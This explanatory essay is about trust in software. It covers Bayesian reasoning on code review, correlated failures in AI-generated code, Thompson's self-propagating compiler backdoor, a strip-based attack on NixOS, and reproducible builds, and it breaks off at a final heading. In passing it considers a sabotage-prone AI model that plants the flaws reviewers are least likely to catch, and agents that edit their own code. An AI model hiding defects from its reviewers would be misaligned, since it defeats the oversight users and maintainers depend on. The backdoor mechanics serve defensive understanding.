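# How trust shifts from inspected output to the system that produced it

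## Judging an output by itself or by what produced it

Trust in software depends partly on examining it and partly on knowing what produced it. Most people rely almost entirely on the second. Hardly anyone who installs a web browser reads its code; they trust the company that made it and the tools that company used, usually without knowing what those tools are. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how far this reliance goes by describing a compiler, the tool that turns code into a runnable program, that could plant hidden behavior in other programs without leaving a trace in the code that programmers read. The problem has returned, and is harder, now that language models write a substantial share of new code.

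### Source code, binaries and weights

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Rust that people can read and edit. A processor cannot run that text, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions. Users run the binary, but the translation has removed most of what helped people read the source, such as comments and the names the programmer chose. Someone who has only the binary must work out the program's purpose from steps as small as "copy this number, compare it with that one, jump if they differ".

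A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, either prose or source code, a fragment at a time. Its developers set up a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. These weights, rather than rules written by a person, then determine how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a dense web of connections that "no human can easily decipher". When a compiler mistranslates a program, its developers can in principle find the faulty line in the compiler's source code, but a language model's weights contain no such line.

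Compilers and language models work very differently, but both make things that other people use, so the same terms can describe both. A *generator* is any system that produces something, such as a compiler, a build tool or a language model. An *artifact* is a finished thing that someone might examine, such as a program, a dataset or a proof. *Inspection* means reading or testing the artifact itself to learn whether it has some wanted property. *Legibility* is how much a competent reader can learn from an artifact about what it will do. Source code is fairly legible, a binary much less so, and a file of weights hardly at all. People most often want to establish that an artifact has no *backdoor*, meaning hidden behavior that serves someone other than the user and often appears only after a particular input.

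### Evaluating the output and evaluating the process

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). A process P produces an output O, and someone wants to know whether O has a property X. They can evaluate either O or P. Carlsmith's example is a string theory textbook some professors wrote, where X is being broadly accurate and up to date. A physicist might read the book and check its claims. Anyone else will look at the professors' reputation and the peer review. Carlsmith's concern is whether AI systems could safely take over AI safety research, but the distinction isn't specific to AI.

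Carlsmith adds that evaluating the process matters more as the ability to evaluate the output weakens. The two kinds of evidence are nearly separate in the textbook case, but other examples in the essay show that judging an output can depend on assumptions about what produced it. A detective, for example, believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. Those qualities count as evidence only because the detective assumes that Bob could not invent a story that good. If Bob were vastly more intelligent than the detective, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

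A manager's review of an employee's code may be good enough to catch innocent mistakes but not bugs that the employee is trying to hide. The evaluation still works if the manager also has solid grounds for thinking that the employee isn't hiding any. So what people think of as plain inspection often relies on a belief about what produced the output, and they notice this only when they begin to doubt that belief.

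Inspections that require no belief about what produced the output are surprisingly hard to find. Carlsmith gives a possible example, which is asking for the two prime factors of a number of reasonable size. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together, and even the cleverest and most hostile source cannot cheat. Ordinary tests of a solar cell are adequate if an ordinary company made it, but it is not obvious that they would be adequate if an arbitrarily powerful adversary had designed the cell to pass them. Most software is more like the solar cell than the factors, although formal proofs can bring some of it closer to the factoring case.

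### The argument in steps

The claim that trust moves from artifacts to generators can be set out as follows.

1. People learn whether an artifact is harmful from inspecting it and from what they know about its generator.
2. Inspection misses some harmful artifacts, and for some kinds of artifact it misses nearly all of them.
3. The more harmful artifacts an inspection would miss, the less a clean result should change anyone's estimate.
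4. Therefore, where inspection would miss nearly all of them, a person's confidence in the artifact should be about what it would have been on knowledge of the generator alone.
5. Most generators are themselves artifacts that some other generator made, so the same question arises again one step back.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and premise 3 is a matter of probability and hard to dispute. The disagreements are mostly about premise 2, an empirical claim whose truth varies greatly with the artifact. It is false for prime factors, since checking them misses nothing. Premise 5 made Thompson's demonstration unsettling, because inspecting the compiler's source code does not end the regress if an older compiler has to translate that source.

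Unreadable artifacts can be safe, and the conclusion in step 4 does not imply otherwise. Billions of people run binaries that nobody has read, mostly without harm, because the compilers that produced them are good. The conclusion also provides no knowledge about the generator, so a person who cannot inspect the output and knows nothing about its source is left uncertain about whether to trust it.

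### Why inspection misses things

An output may be too long to examine, too hard to understand, in a form people cannot read, or built to deceive whoever examines it. These are separate problems. For example, more readers would help with length but might not help with deception.

Working programmers complain about the length of the code they have to review. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that human review of code written by AI agents gives no real assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible code with a subtle error in them, and the human approves because the code looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too much effort. Faster agents lengthen the review queue, which makes reviews more cursory. Monperrus argues from existing evidence and reports no new experiment, and the record of what reviewers do is less bleak than the paper implies.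 Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined public projects on GitHub in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, projects accepted more than half of agent-written changes with no human review. By early 2026, that share had dropped to roughly 14%, about the same as for changes that people wrote.

For 40.1% of agent-written changes in the same data, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agent-written code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reader, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. In either case, the figures count reviews and do not measure how much the reviewers would have caught.

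Difficulty is another obstacle to inspection, even in short programs. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines. The code had a common and supposedly easy security flaw, which was that it accepted input from users without checking it. After the first review, the experimenters warned the participants that the code had a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Sixty still could not find it, although they had all the relevant code in front of them, in a familiar language.

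An output is hard to judge by itself when people can't read it. With special tools and a lot of patience, a reader can recover some of a binary's logic, but nobody has a general method for predicting what a language model will do by reading its weights. Both can be tested by running them, but tests only sample their behavior and will rarely reveal a backdoor that only one particular input triggers.

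Unlike the other obstacles, such as a program's length, deception depends on the generator. A program built to get past a reviewer is hard to check because of who wrote it and what they knew about the reviewer.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Let p be the probability, before inspection, that the generator produced a harmful artifact. Let d, the *detection rate*, be the probability that inspection finds a harmful defect if there is one. Assume for now that harmless artifacts always pass.

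An artifact that passes is either harmful and missed, which has probability p(1 − d), or harmless, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an artifact is harmful given that it passed is the first of them divided by the total:

**p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

Suppose a generator with p = 0.3 produces 1,000 programs, and each goes through an inspection with d = 0.9. Of the 300 harmful programs, the inspection catches 270 and misses 30. All 700 harmless programs pass, so 730 pass in total, and 30 of those, about 4%, are harmful.

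| Chance of harm before inspection (p) | Detection rate (d) | Chance of harm after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | about 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | about 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | about 28% |

When d is 0, the formula reduces to p, so the inspection changes nothing and any confidence in the output comes entirely from the generator. When d is 1, the formula gives 0, and the generator no longer matters. Between these values, trust shifts gradually from the artifact to its maker as d falls, with no threshold of complexity at which it jumps.

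The table also shows that a good inspection does not make up for a bad generator. A program from the worse source that has passed a 90% inspection is still about four times as likely to be harmful as an uninspected program from the better source. The reason is easier to see in terms of odds, the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. Passing an inspection multiplies the odds by 1 − d, whatever they were to begin with. A 90% inspection therefore cuts the odds of harm to a tenth, which can still be high if they started high.

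Naval searchers use the same formula when they sweep a square of seabed and find no wreck. In shallow water, finding nothing nearly rules the square out, but in deep water it barely lowers the odds that the wreck is there, because the sweep could easily miss it.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) comes close to measuring d for code. The researchers planted two flaws in a code change and had 150 developers review it. The code put sensitive information into an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Among reviewers who got no special instructions, 3% found the first flaw and 21% found the second. Among those told to look for security problems, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. Adding a checklist brought no further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to those flaws.

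With p = 0.3, a clean report from the uninstructed reviewers would leave the chance of harm at about 29% for a flaw of the first kind and 25% for one of the second. A clean report from the instructed reviewers would lower it to about 19% and 14%, so one sentence of instruction made a large difference. The detection rate of code review depends on the defect, the reviewer, and what the reviewer is thinking about at the time, so treating it as a constant is misleading.

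The uninstructed reviewers may be the more realistic ones. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them code with an AI assistant. None of those they observed put security requirements into the first prompt, including people who had just explained the relevant dangers in their interviews. The engineers also trusted routine boilerplate and security-critical code about equally. The sample is small, but the pattern is worrying because the study also found that engineers using these assistants leave most of their thinking about security until they review the code.

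Testing also has a detection rate, which can sometimes be calculated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write many versions of one program and kept only those that passed 200 random test cases. They then ran the surviving versions on a million cases, and each failed 387 times on average. A 200-case test would catch a program with that failure rate only about 7% of the time. Passing the first test was therefore almost no evidence that a version was free of such rare faults, though the test did weed out plainly broken programs.

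The factor 1 − d assumes that harmless artifacts always pass. If inspection wrongly rejects a fraction f of them, passing multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − d)/(1 − f) instead. A reviewer who rejects half of all artifacts at random has a detection rate d of 50%, but f is also 50%, so the ratio is 1 and a pass carries no information. Rejecting more artifacts at random raises d but doesn't make a pass more informative.

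### Defects that suit the inspector's blind spots

The formula treats p, which describes the generator, and d, which describes the inspection, as separate quantities. This is a fair approximation for accidental defects. A careless generator's defects don't depend on who will check them, so the relevant d is an average over the kinds of defect that occur.

A hostile generator might be a compiler that an attacker has altered, or a model that training has left with a tendency to sabotage. If it can predict how people will inspect the result, it can favor the defects they are worst at finding, so the relevant d is the lowest among the defects it could introduce. In the 2022 experiment of Braz and colleagues, a saboteur facing the uninstructed reviewers would have picked the flaw with the 3% detection rate, making the 21% rate irrelevant. In their earlier experiment, half of the participants reviewed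 code with a textbook version of a flaw, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field, and the telltale pattern was visible in the code. The others reviewed code that failed to reject a negative number. Both flaws had the same root cause and much the same remedy, but Braz and colleagues found that the visible textbook pattern made detection much easier. A saboteur could therefore make such a flaw harder to find by leaving the pattern out.

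Suspicion about a generator should therefore lower trust in its output in two ways. It raises p, and it also lowers the d that one can reasonably assume, because the track record of the inspection comes mostly from honest mistakes. The last row of the table, with p at 0.3 and d at 0.1, is the natural combination for a source that one has reason to think hostile.

Inspection also changes which kinds of harmful program remain. Suppose that out of 1,000 programs, nine contain a harmful accidental bug and one contains a planted backdoor, and that inspection finds 90% of the accidental bugs and 10% of the backdoors. On average, 0.9 programs of each kind get through. Inspection has cut the number of harmful programs from ten to 1.8, but backdoors now account for half of them instead of a tenth. A team that judges its reviewers by the number of bugs they catch would not notice this shift.

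### Failures that arrive together

The formula also covers only one artifact at a time, and generators usually make more than one. Suppose 100 programs each have a 1% chance of being harmful. If they are *independent*, meaning that one being harmful doesn't change the chance that another is, there will typically be zero, one or two harmful programs, and the chance that all 100 are harmful is negligible. If instead all 100 come from one compiler, which has a 1% chance of carrying a backdoor that it inserts into everything, each program still has a 1% chance of being harmful, and the expected number of harmful programs is still one. But now there is a 99% chance that none are harmful and a 1% chance that all of them are. Engineers call the second case a *common-cause failure*.

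Redundancy is much less effective when failures share a cause. Suppose three programs vote on each answer, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If they fail independently, at least two are wrong together about 0.03% of the time. If all their failures have a common cause, all three are wrong together 1% of the time, so the two extra programs don't reduce the error rate.

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by commissioning several versions of a program from separate teams and taking a majority vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defense program without communicating, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which produced 48 usable versions using several companies' models and three programming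 languages. Of a million test cases, 429 caused two or more versions to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups showed no failures. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, which seems right as engineering advice. For the question of trust, the comparison with independence matters more. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have had fewer than one failure per million. Many of the shared faults also traced back to hard or ambiguous passages in the written specification that every model had received, so the specification was part of the common cause.

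Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit expected from voting among several programs is achieved in practice. They used twelve models and 224 programming problems. They tested for independence by counting shared failures. If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests, one shared failure would be expected by chance, and a number well above that suggests a link. They then divided the improvement from voting by the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The ratio was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, but it fell below 0.3 when all the programs in a group came from the same model. Mixing models therefore helps more than asking one model several times.

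Models from different companies are not necessarily independent of each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Overlapping training data is one likely explanation. Forecasting is very different from programming, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for code, but they are evidence against treating models as independent just because different companies made them.

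*The Subjectivity of Monoculture (2026)* raises a serious objection to all these comparisons. Models may fail together only because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that half of the questions are easy and neither of two models fails them, while on the hard half each model fails at random 50% of the time. Each then fails 25% of all questions, and a naive calculation predicts that both will fail on 6.25%. In fact both fail on 12.5%, twice as many, even though the models have no connection. Nogueira and colleagues analyze ordinary tests and edge cases separately to reduce this effect, but this probably does not remove it. Shared failures harm someone who relies on a vote among models whatever their origin, but someone who wants to know whether another model would do better needs to know whether the fault lies in the models or in the task.

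*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest sign of a common cause outside the laboratory. The study covered the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and several thousand code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. The researchers found nearly identical insecure passages in projects with no developers in common, and they attribute the spread to shared models. They used their own detector to infer which code was AI-written, so the attribution depends on the detector's accuracy. The passages contained ordinary errors, which can recur without anyone intending them.

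If a generator puts a backdoor into every program it makes, the inspector has the advantage of many chances to catch it. Even with a detection rate of only 10%, separate inspections of 50 such programs would find at least one backdoor more than 99% of the time, and finding one would cast doubt on the other 49. This depends on the inspections not sharing a blind spot, since inspectors who all lack the same piece of knowledge will all miss the same thing. It also depends on the generator tampering often. If it tampers with just one of the 50 programs, the chance of catching it falls to 10%.

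## How a compiler can hide a backdoor that its source code does not show

Source code is a reliable guide to a binary only if the compiler translated it faithfully. Someone who doubts the compiler can read its source code too, but Thompson showed in his October 1983 Turing Award lecture that even this may not help. The lecture appeared in print in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

The attack exploits the ordinary practice of using an older compiler to build a new one. Programmers often write the compiler for a language in that same language. The C compiler, for example, is a C program, so turning its source into a binary requires a C compiler that already runs, usually the previous version. Thompson built up to the attack in three stages, and the first two look harmless.

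### A program that prints itself

Thompson began with a student pastime, which was to write a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source code. This sounds impossible. A program that held its whole text in quotation marks would also have to hold the quoted text in further quotation marks, and so on forever. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice, as this English instruction does:

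*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out the instruction itself. Programmers now call a program that prints its own source code a quine. Thompson needed two facts about quines: another program can easily write one, and a quine can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with everything else. In a compiler, that material can be a backdoor. It is copied just as the words "and ring a bell" would be if they were added in both places in the instruction above.

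### A number that survives only in the binary

C programmers write \n for a new line in a piece of text. The compiler must replace those two symbols with the numerical code for a new line, which is 10 on most machines. In Thompson's example, the compiler source has a rule that amounts to "on reaching \n, produce \n", and it doesn't contain the number 10. This seemingly circular rule works because the older compiler that translates this source already turns \n into 10.

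Suppose a programmer wants to add \v, for a vertical tab. A circular rule for \v fails at first, because the existing compiler has no number for it and rejects the source. So the programmer writes the character's code, 11, into the source, compiles it and installs the result. The installed compiler can handle \v, so the programmer can now replace the 11 with the circular rule. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler binary passes it on to the next. Thompson said this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

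This benign example shows that a compiler's source does not completely determine what its binary does. Part of the binary's behavior comes from the earlier compiler binary that translated the source.

### The two insertions

In the last stage, Thompson replaced the number with a backdoor. He changed the compiler to recognize the source of the Unix login program, which checks users' passwords, and compile it into a binary that accepted either the user's real password or a fixed one he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this *login insertion*.

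Thompson therefore added a *copying insertion*, which detected the compiler's own source and put both insertions into the new binary. The inserted code has to include a copy of itself, so it uses the same technique as the self-printing program. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the binary, and restored the original source. The term *trusting-trust attack* now refers to any compromise in a build tool that reinserts itself whenever someone rebuilds the tool from clean source.

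Forty years later Russ Cox, one of the developers of the Go programming language, obtained Thompson's code and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix machine. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) gives the file sizes he recorded, so readers can follow a rebuild step by step.

| Step | What a reader of the source sees | What happens in the binary |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the altered compiler source with an honest compiler | Both insertions in plain view, in a file that has grown from 12,902 to 20,501 bytes | The new compiler contains both insertions and is 12,918 bytes long |
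| Restore the original compiler source and compile it with the new compiler | An ordinary compiler | The copying insertion acts, and the result is again 12,918 bytes; an honest compiler makes 10,724 bytes from the same source |
| Install that result and rebuild the compiler once more | The same ordinary compiler | Both insertions are still there, at 12,918 bytes |
| Compile the original login program | An ordinary password check | The login insertion acts, and the program accepts "codenih" as the password for any existing account |

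An auditor who arrived after the first step could read every line of both programs and find no backdoor, because neither source file contains one.

Compiler developers often compile a compiler with itself and check that the output stops changing, but this test doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because a backdoored compiler can also reproduce itself consistently. When Cox first rebuilt the backdoored compiler from clean source, the old and new binaries differed by six bytes, only because each contained the name of its source file. One more rebuild produced an identical binary. In his dissertation on detecting Thompson's attack, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), David Wheeler points out that the test finds many accidental errors but that a corrupted compiler can pass it.

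### The Air Force report behind the idea

Thompson credited the idea for the attack to an Air Force report that he could no longer find. The report was *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. The two officers had studied whether Multics, an operating system sold by Honeywell, was secure enough for people with different security clearances to share one computer at the Pentagon, and concluded that it was not.

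Part of Karger and Schell's report deals with backdoors, which they called trap doors. A change made directly to a binary does not appear in the source, and recompiling the program removes it. They pointed out that regular recompilation would not protect a system if a backdoor in the compiler put the change back each time. Most of the core of Multics was written in a language called PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler, so the backdoor could also survive a rebuild of the compiler. Karger and Schell guessed that this attack would cost about five times as much as the ones they had carried out, and added that a foreign agent would consider even a cost several hundred times higher to be minor.

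Karger and Schell described the compiler backdoor without building one. They did plant a simpler, deliberately harmless backdoor in the MIT system where Multics was developed. *Thirty Years Later* (2002) reports that Honeywell then shipped it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software. Nobody found it until about a year after their original report came out, although they had hinted at it there. They sent Thompson a copy of that report after his lecture appeared, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

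### What Thompson built

The code remained private for decades. At a conference in March 2023, Thompson mentioned that he still had it and that nobody had ever asked to see it. Cox watched a recording that September and asked, and Thompson sent him 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. From another copy that had survived on old tapes, Cox worked out that Thompson had finished the code by June 1975. The code compares each line of source, as the compiler reads it, with a few fixed pieces of text, and adds more text where it finds a match. Cox had imagined that it analyzed programs deep inside the compiler. He also wrote a version for the modern Go compiler, and it too survived a rebuild from clean source.

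Getting the chance to replace a compiler binary that other people use is probably harder for an attacker than programming the backdoor. Thompson did both, and induced another group at Bell Labs to install his backdoored compiler.

Accounts of what happened next differ. The earliest is *Joy of reproduction* (1982), a message that Dennis Ritchie, the other main creator of Unix, posted before the lecture. Ritchie wrote that the backdoor lasted several months, until someone copied in a clean binary from another system. Cox compared many later tellings and concluded that the group noticed its compiler getting bigger each time it compiled itself. Thompson told Cox that this was "just a bug" that added an extra byte each round. At the 2023 conference, Thompson said that the group had broken the backdoor without finding out what it was. Wheeler's dissertation says that nobody detected the attack,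 which seems too strong if people noticed that something was wrong with the compiler. Nobody found the backdoor by reading source code in any of these versions, and both the sign of a problem and the fix came from binaries. The accounts also agree that the compiler never left Bell Labs.

### How far the moral holds

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Taken literally, this rules out nearly all software, including most of what people write for themselves. A programmer who writes a login program alone still needs a compiler. One who also writes the compiler needs an existing program to translate it and a processor to run the result. Thompson said that the attack could equally well have used an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and that bugs at lower levels are harder to find. Totally creating a program would therefore have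 to include designing the chip it runs on.

The moral is also slightly wrong. If the other group at Bell Labs had typed every line of the login program themselves, they would have been protected from a malicious author of that program, but the compiler would still have altered it.

The printed lecture opens with a milder suggestion, that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. Thompson is recommending evidence about the generator, and such evidence can come in degrees. But the attack makes this advice harder to follow. A compiler's programmers may be honest while someone else has tampered with the binary they use, so a user is also relying on everyone who has had the chance to replace a binary anywhere in the chain of older compilers.

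Cox points out that an attacker has easier options than Thompson's, such as publishing malicious source code that nobody will check. This is a good reason not to rank trusting-trust attacks among the most likely threats. It is weaker evidence that they don't happen because, as Cox also says, almost nobody checks whether the binaries they run match the source.

The demonstration proves that a program can have a backdoor even though its source code and the compiler's source code are both clean, and that recompiling everything may not remove it. This is a narrower claim than the moral. Reading the source has no chance of finding this kind of backdoor, so a clean audit does not change the probability that one is present. Telling reviewers what to look for, which helped in the experiments of Braz and colleagues, would not help here, because the files would not contain the defect. *Certified Compilation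 based on Gödel Numbers* (2025), a paper on another way to check compilers, draws a conclusion with about the right scope, that auditing source code *alone* cannot guarantee the absence of malicious behavior.

A check could still find the backdoor, because it is in the binary, where it takes up space and has effects. In Cox's run, the tampered compiler was 2,194 bytes (about 20%) larger than the clean one, which anyone with both files could easily have seen. But it is hard for a defender to get a clean binary for comparison, or a trustworthy tool for inspecting the suspect one.

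Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) explains why the simple remedies fall short. People could compare the compiler's binary with its source by hand, but compilers are too large and change too fast. A tool could automate the comparison, but modern compilers rearrange programs so heavily that it would be about as complicated as a compiler. Switching to an interpreted language, which another program runs directly from the source, only moves the problem to that program. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor, because testers would have to guess its secret password.

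Most of these obstacles depend on how much effort the defender can spend and which tools they already have. Wheeler reports that Thompson also altered the disassembler, which displays a binary's instructions in readable form, to hide the insertions, though the code that Cox published does not include this change. A disassembler from an unaffected system would have shown the insertions. Thompson's attack also depends on the defender having only one compiler. Diverse double-compiling, the technique named in Wheeler's title, removes that condition by using a second.

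A virus called Induc began spreading among users of the Delphi programming language in 2009. Lipovský (2011) reports in *Win32/Induc.C* that it infected a standard library that goes into every Delphi program, so developers whose own source code was clean produced infected software. The virus altered the library's source file, compiled it, and then restored the original text. Early versions only spread, but one from August 2011 also downloaded other malicious software, including a program that stole passwords.

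Induc spread when an infected program ran on a computer with Delphi installed and altered the library there. It put hidden code into software on real machines while the source looked clean. It was not quite a trusting-trust attack, because it did not depend on anyone rebuilding the compiler. The virus itself could still be inspected, and Lipovský, who worked for the antivirus company ESET, took it apart and described in detail how it worked.

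### Whether a compiler can keep recognizing itself

A serious objection to Thompson's attack is that changes to the compiler could disable it. The insertion that copies the attack into each new compiler works only if it recognizes the compiler's source, and Thompson's code did this by looking for particular lines. If a maintainer had rewritten one of those lines for an unrelated reason, the next compiler could have been built without the malicious code.

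Cox found that this weakness stops the backdoor from working on the previous release of Unix, from 1974. The backdoor was in a part of the compiler that, in that release, processed only files beginning with the character #. The compiler's own source file did not begin with #, so the backdoor could not have copied itself.

Wheeler calls this weakness fragility, and includes cases where an insertion acts at the wrong time or does the wrong thing. He argues that it helps defenders less than one might expect. An attacker can include many insertions, each triggered by something different, so that some still work after any given change. A backdoor in another program, such as login, may let the attacker back in to install a new version. When an insertion malfunctions, it tends to look like a mysterious compiler bug, which programmers often work around without investigating.

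Wheeler also concedes that each additional insertion or break-in is another chance of discovery. So the objection seems fairly strong against the popular idea that a backdoor planted once could survive for decades in a compiler that people are actively rewriting, but it is much weaker against an attacker patient enough to return every few years.

A backdoor stops spreading when it fails to recognize the compiler, but this does little to reassure a defender. Nobody learns that the backdoor was ever there, and programs compiled earlier keep their backdoors until someone recompiles them. If the compiler's source has changed a great deal, a defender has some reason to think an old backdoor has died out, but can't confirm it from the source.

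### The same attack without a compiler

An attacker can avoid the problem of changing source code by choosing a tool that never reads it. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026), Malka, Sharma and colleagues used *strip*, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished binaries. They worked with NixOS, a Linux distribution (a complete operating system assembled from many software packages).

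The maintainers of a distribution can't build everything from source, because they need tools to build the first tools. They start from a *bootstrap seed*, a set of ready-made binaries, and use it to build newer tools in several stages. The seed for NixOS has about twenty programs, among them a C compiler and strip. Malka and colleagues give three conditions under which a tool in such a process can carry a backdoor forward:

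1. The builders rely on a ready-made copy of the tool before they build the tool from source.
2. An earlier copy of the tool modifies each newly built copy.
3. The modified copy later does the same job for its own successor.

Strip meets all three conditions. It is in the seed. NixOS normally runs strip on the new binaries at the end of each package's build, so when the package contains strip itself, the old copy processes the new one. Later stages then use the new copy. The conditions are not limited to compilers, or even to conventional software, so they could also describe a coding agent that edits its own code.

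The researchers replaced strip in the seed with a tampered copy, without changing any source code or build instructions. During the bootstrap, an untampered compiler translates the clean source of strip into a clean binary. The tampered strip then processes that binary and adds the hidden code to it. This new strip does the same to the next one. When the bootstrap ends, the finished tools are infected but no longer refer to the seed, so checking them for leftover links to it would not reveal the tampering.

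The hidden code identifies strip by the name of the running program, so it would keep working even if the maintainers completely rewrote strip's source. It still depends on that name and on the format of Linux binaries, but these change much less often than the source of a program under active development.

To measure how far the infection spread, Malka and colleagues made the hidden code print a harmless message whenever an infected program started. They built the NixOS graphical installer, which draws on 1,199 package outputs. Of the 3,791 programs they could start from the command line, 3,790 printed the message. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions turn strip off. The infected programs included some written in Rust and Go, because strip works on binaries from any language, whereas Thompson's compiler could infect only C programs.

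Every package built successfully, and none of the functional tests failed. The tests were fairly realistic. They ran the whole system in a virtual machine, used its graphical applications, and installed NixOS from scratch. But they missed the infection because they check whether software works, and the infected programs still worked.

The figure of 3,790 out of 3,791 is a share of the command-line programs in one installer, not of all the binaries in NixOS, because the prototype handles only certain kinds of binary. It cannot infect shared libraries, which are files of code that many programs load, or software for other types of processor. Malka and colleagues warn that the attack may not work unchanged on other distributions, which have different bootstraps and may not run strip by default. They also assume that the attacker can replace a program in the seed. They mention ways this might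 happen, such as breaking into the system that publishes the seed, but their experiment did not test how difficult this would be.

The researchers also deliberately made the prototype easy to find. It printed a message, labeled its own code, and infected everything it could so that they could count the results. They suggest that a real attacker would infect only successive copies of strip until the intended target appeared, perhaps years later, and that this would be extremely hard to detect. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

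Malka and colleagues checked close to forty build tools against their three conditions. Besides strip, only patchelf, which adjusts where a program looks for its libraries, clearly met them all. Two file-copying tools, install and cp, were plausible candidates because they handle new binaries on the way to their final location. Tools such as make, tar and sed did not qualify because they don't normally rewrite finished binaries. The search left out commands that packages run through their own build files, so the list may be incomplete, but it gives defenders somewhere to start. Replacing the compiler would not be enough, because a tampered strip would go on infecting whatever the new compiler produced.

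## Rebuilding software to check that it matches its source

Most people who use free software install binaries that somebody else compiled. Anyone with the source can compile it again and check whether the new binary matches the published one.

Compiling the same program twice often gives slightly different binaries, even when everyone is honest. A build is *reproducible* if anyone can make a bit-for-bit identical copy from the same source, build environment and build instructions. Levsen (2026) gives this usual definition in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk on the Debian Linux distribution.

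### Making a build repeatable

A rebuilder first needs the exact versions of the source, the compiler and every other tool and library that the original build used. Debian's build machines record these versions in a file for each package. In NixOS, the distribution in the strip experiment, every package has a recipe that lists what its build may use, and a sandbox hides everything else on the machine.

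Some variation usually remains, and developers have to remove it cause by cause:

- **Timestamps.** Many programs record when someone compiled them. Levsen's list of common causes has the word "timestamps" six times before it gets to anything else. The usual cure is to give the build a fixed date to use instead of the clock.
- **Paths.** A compiler may copy the name of the folder it worked in, such as /home/alice/project, into the binary.
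- **File order.** An operating system may list the files in a folder in any order, and a tool that combines them in that order will produce different results on different machines. Sorting the list first solves this. Developers can find such problems with disorderfs, a testing tool that scrambles the order on purpose.
- **Randomness.** Some Rust programs have random bytes embedded in them, and other builds record details such as the number of processor cores.

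Training a language model has the same problem on a far larger scale.

Rebuilders then compare *hashes*. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do, so people can compare a few dozen characters instead of exchanging whole binaries.

### When one rebuilder disagrees

Suppose a distributor publishes a binary whose hash begins with 7c1e. Ana, Ben and Chloe each rebuild it. Ana and Ben also get 7c1e, but Chloe gets e90b.

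Chloe's different result shows that the builds did not all use the same process, or that the build is not fully reproducible, but it does not show who is at fault. Chloe may have the wrong version of a library, or an attacker may control her machine. It may also be that the distributor, Ana and Ben all downloaded the same tampered compiler and Chloe has the only clean one, in which case a majority vote would pick the wrong binary.

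Chloe can narrow this down by building again. If she gets a third hash, some randomness probably remains. If she gets e90b again, her setup differs consistently from Ana's. She can then open both binaries in diffoscope, a program that unpacks files and shows where they differ. A stray date is probably harmless, but an unexplained function needs investigating. She can also replace her tools with Ana's one at a time until the hashes agree, which will usually identify the tool responsible.

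Even if all three rebuilders had agreed, their agreement could have been false. If each independently has a 2% chance of being under the attacker's control, the chance that all three are is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But if there is also a 0.1% chance that the compiler they all downloaded is corrupt, the chance of a false agreement is at least 0.1%, more than a hundred times higher. The compiler is a common cause of failure here too, so a fourth rebuilder using it would barely reduce that chance.

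Independent rebuilders are still scarce. Levsen counted five or six installations of the rebuilding software for Debian and asked for more, since users would otherwise have to trust him alone. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system that pools the results of separate rebuilders for Nix, the package manager behind NixOS. Most users get little direct protection so far, because package installers rarely check whether several builders produced the same result.

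### How much software passes

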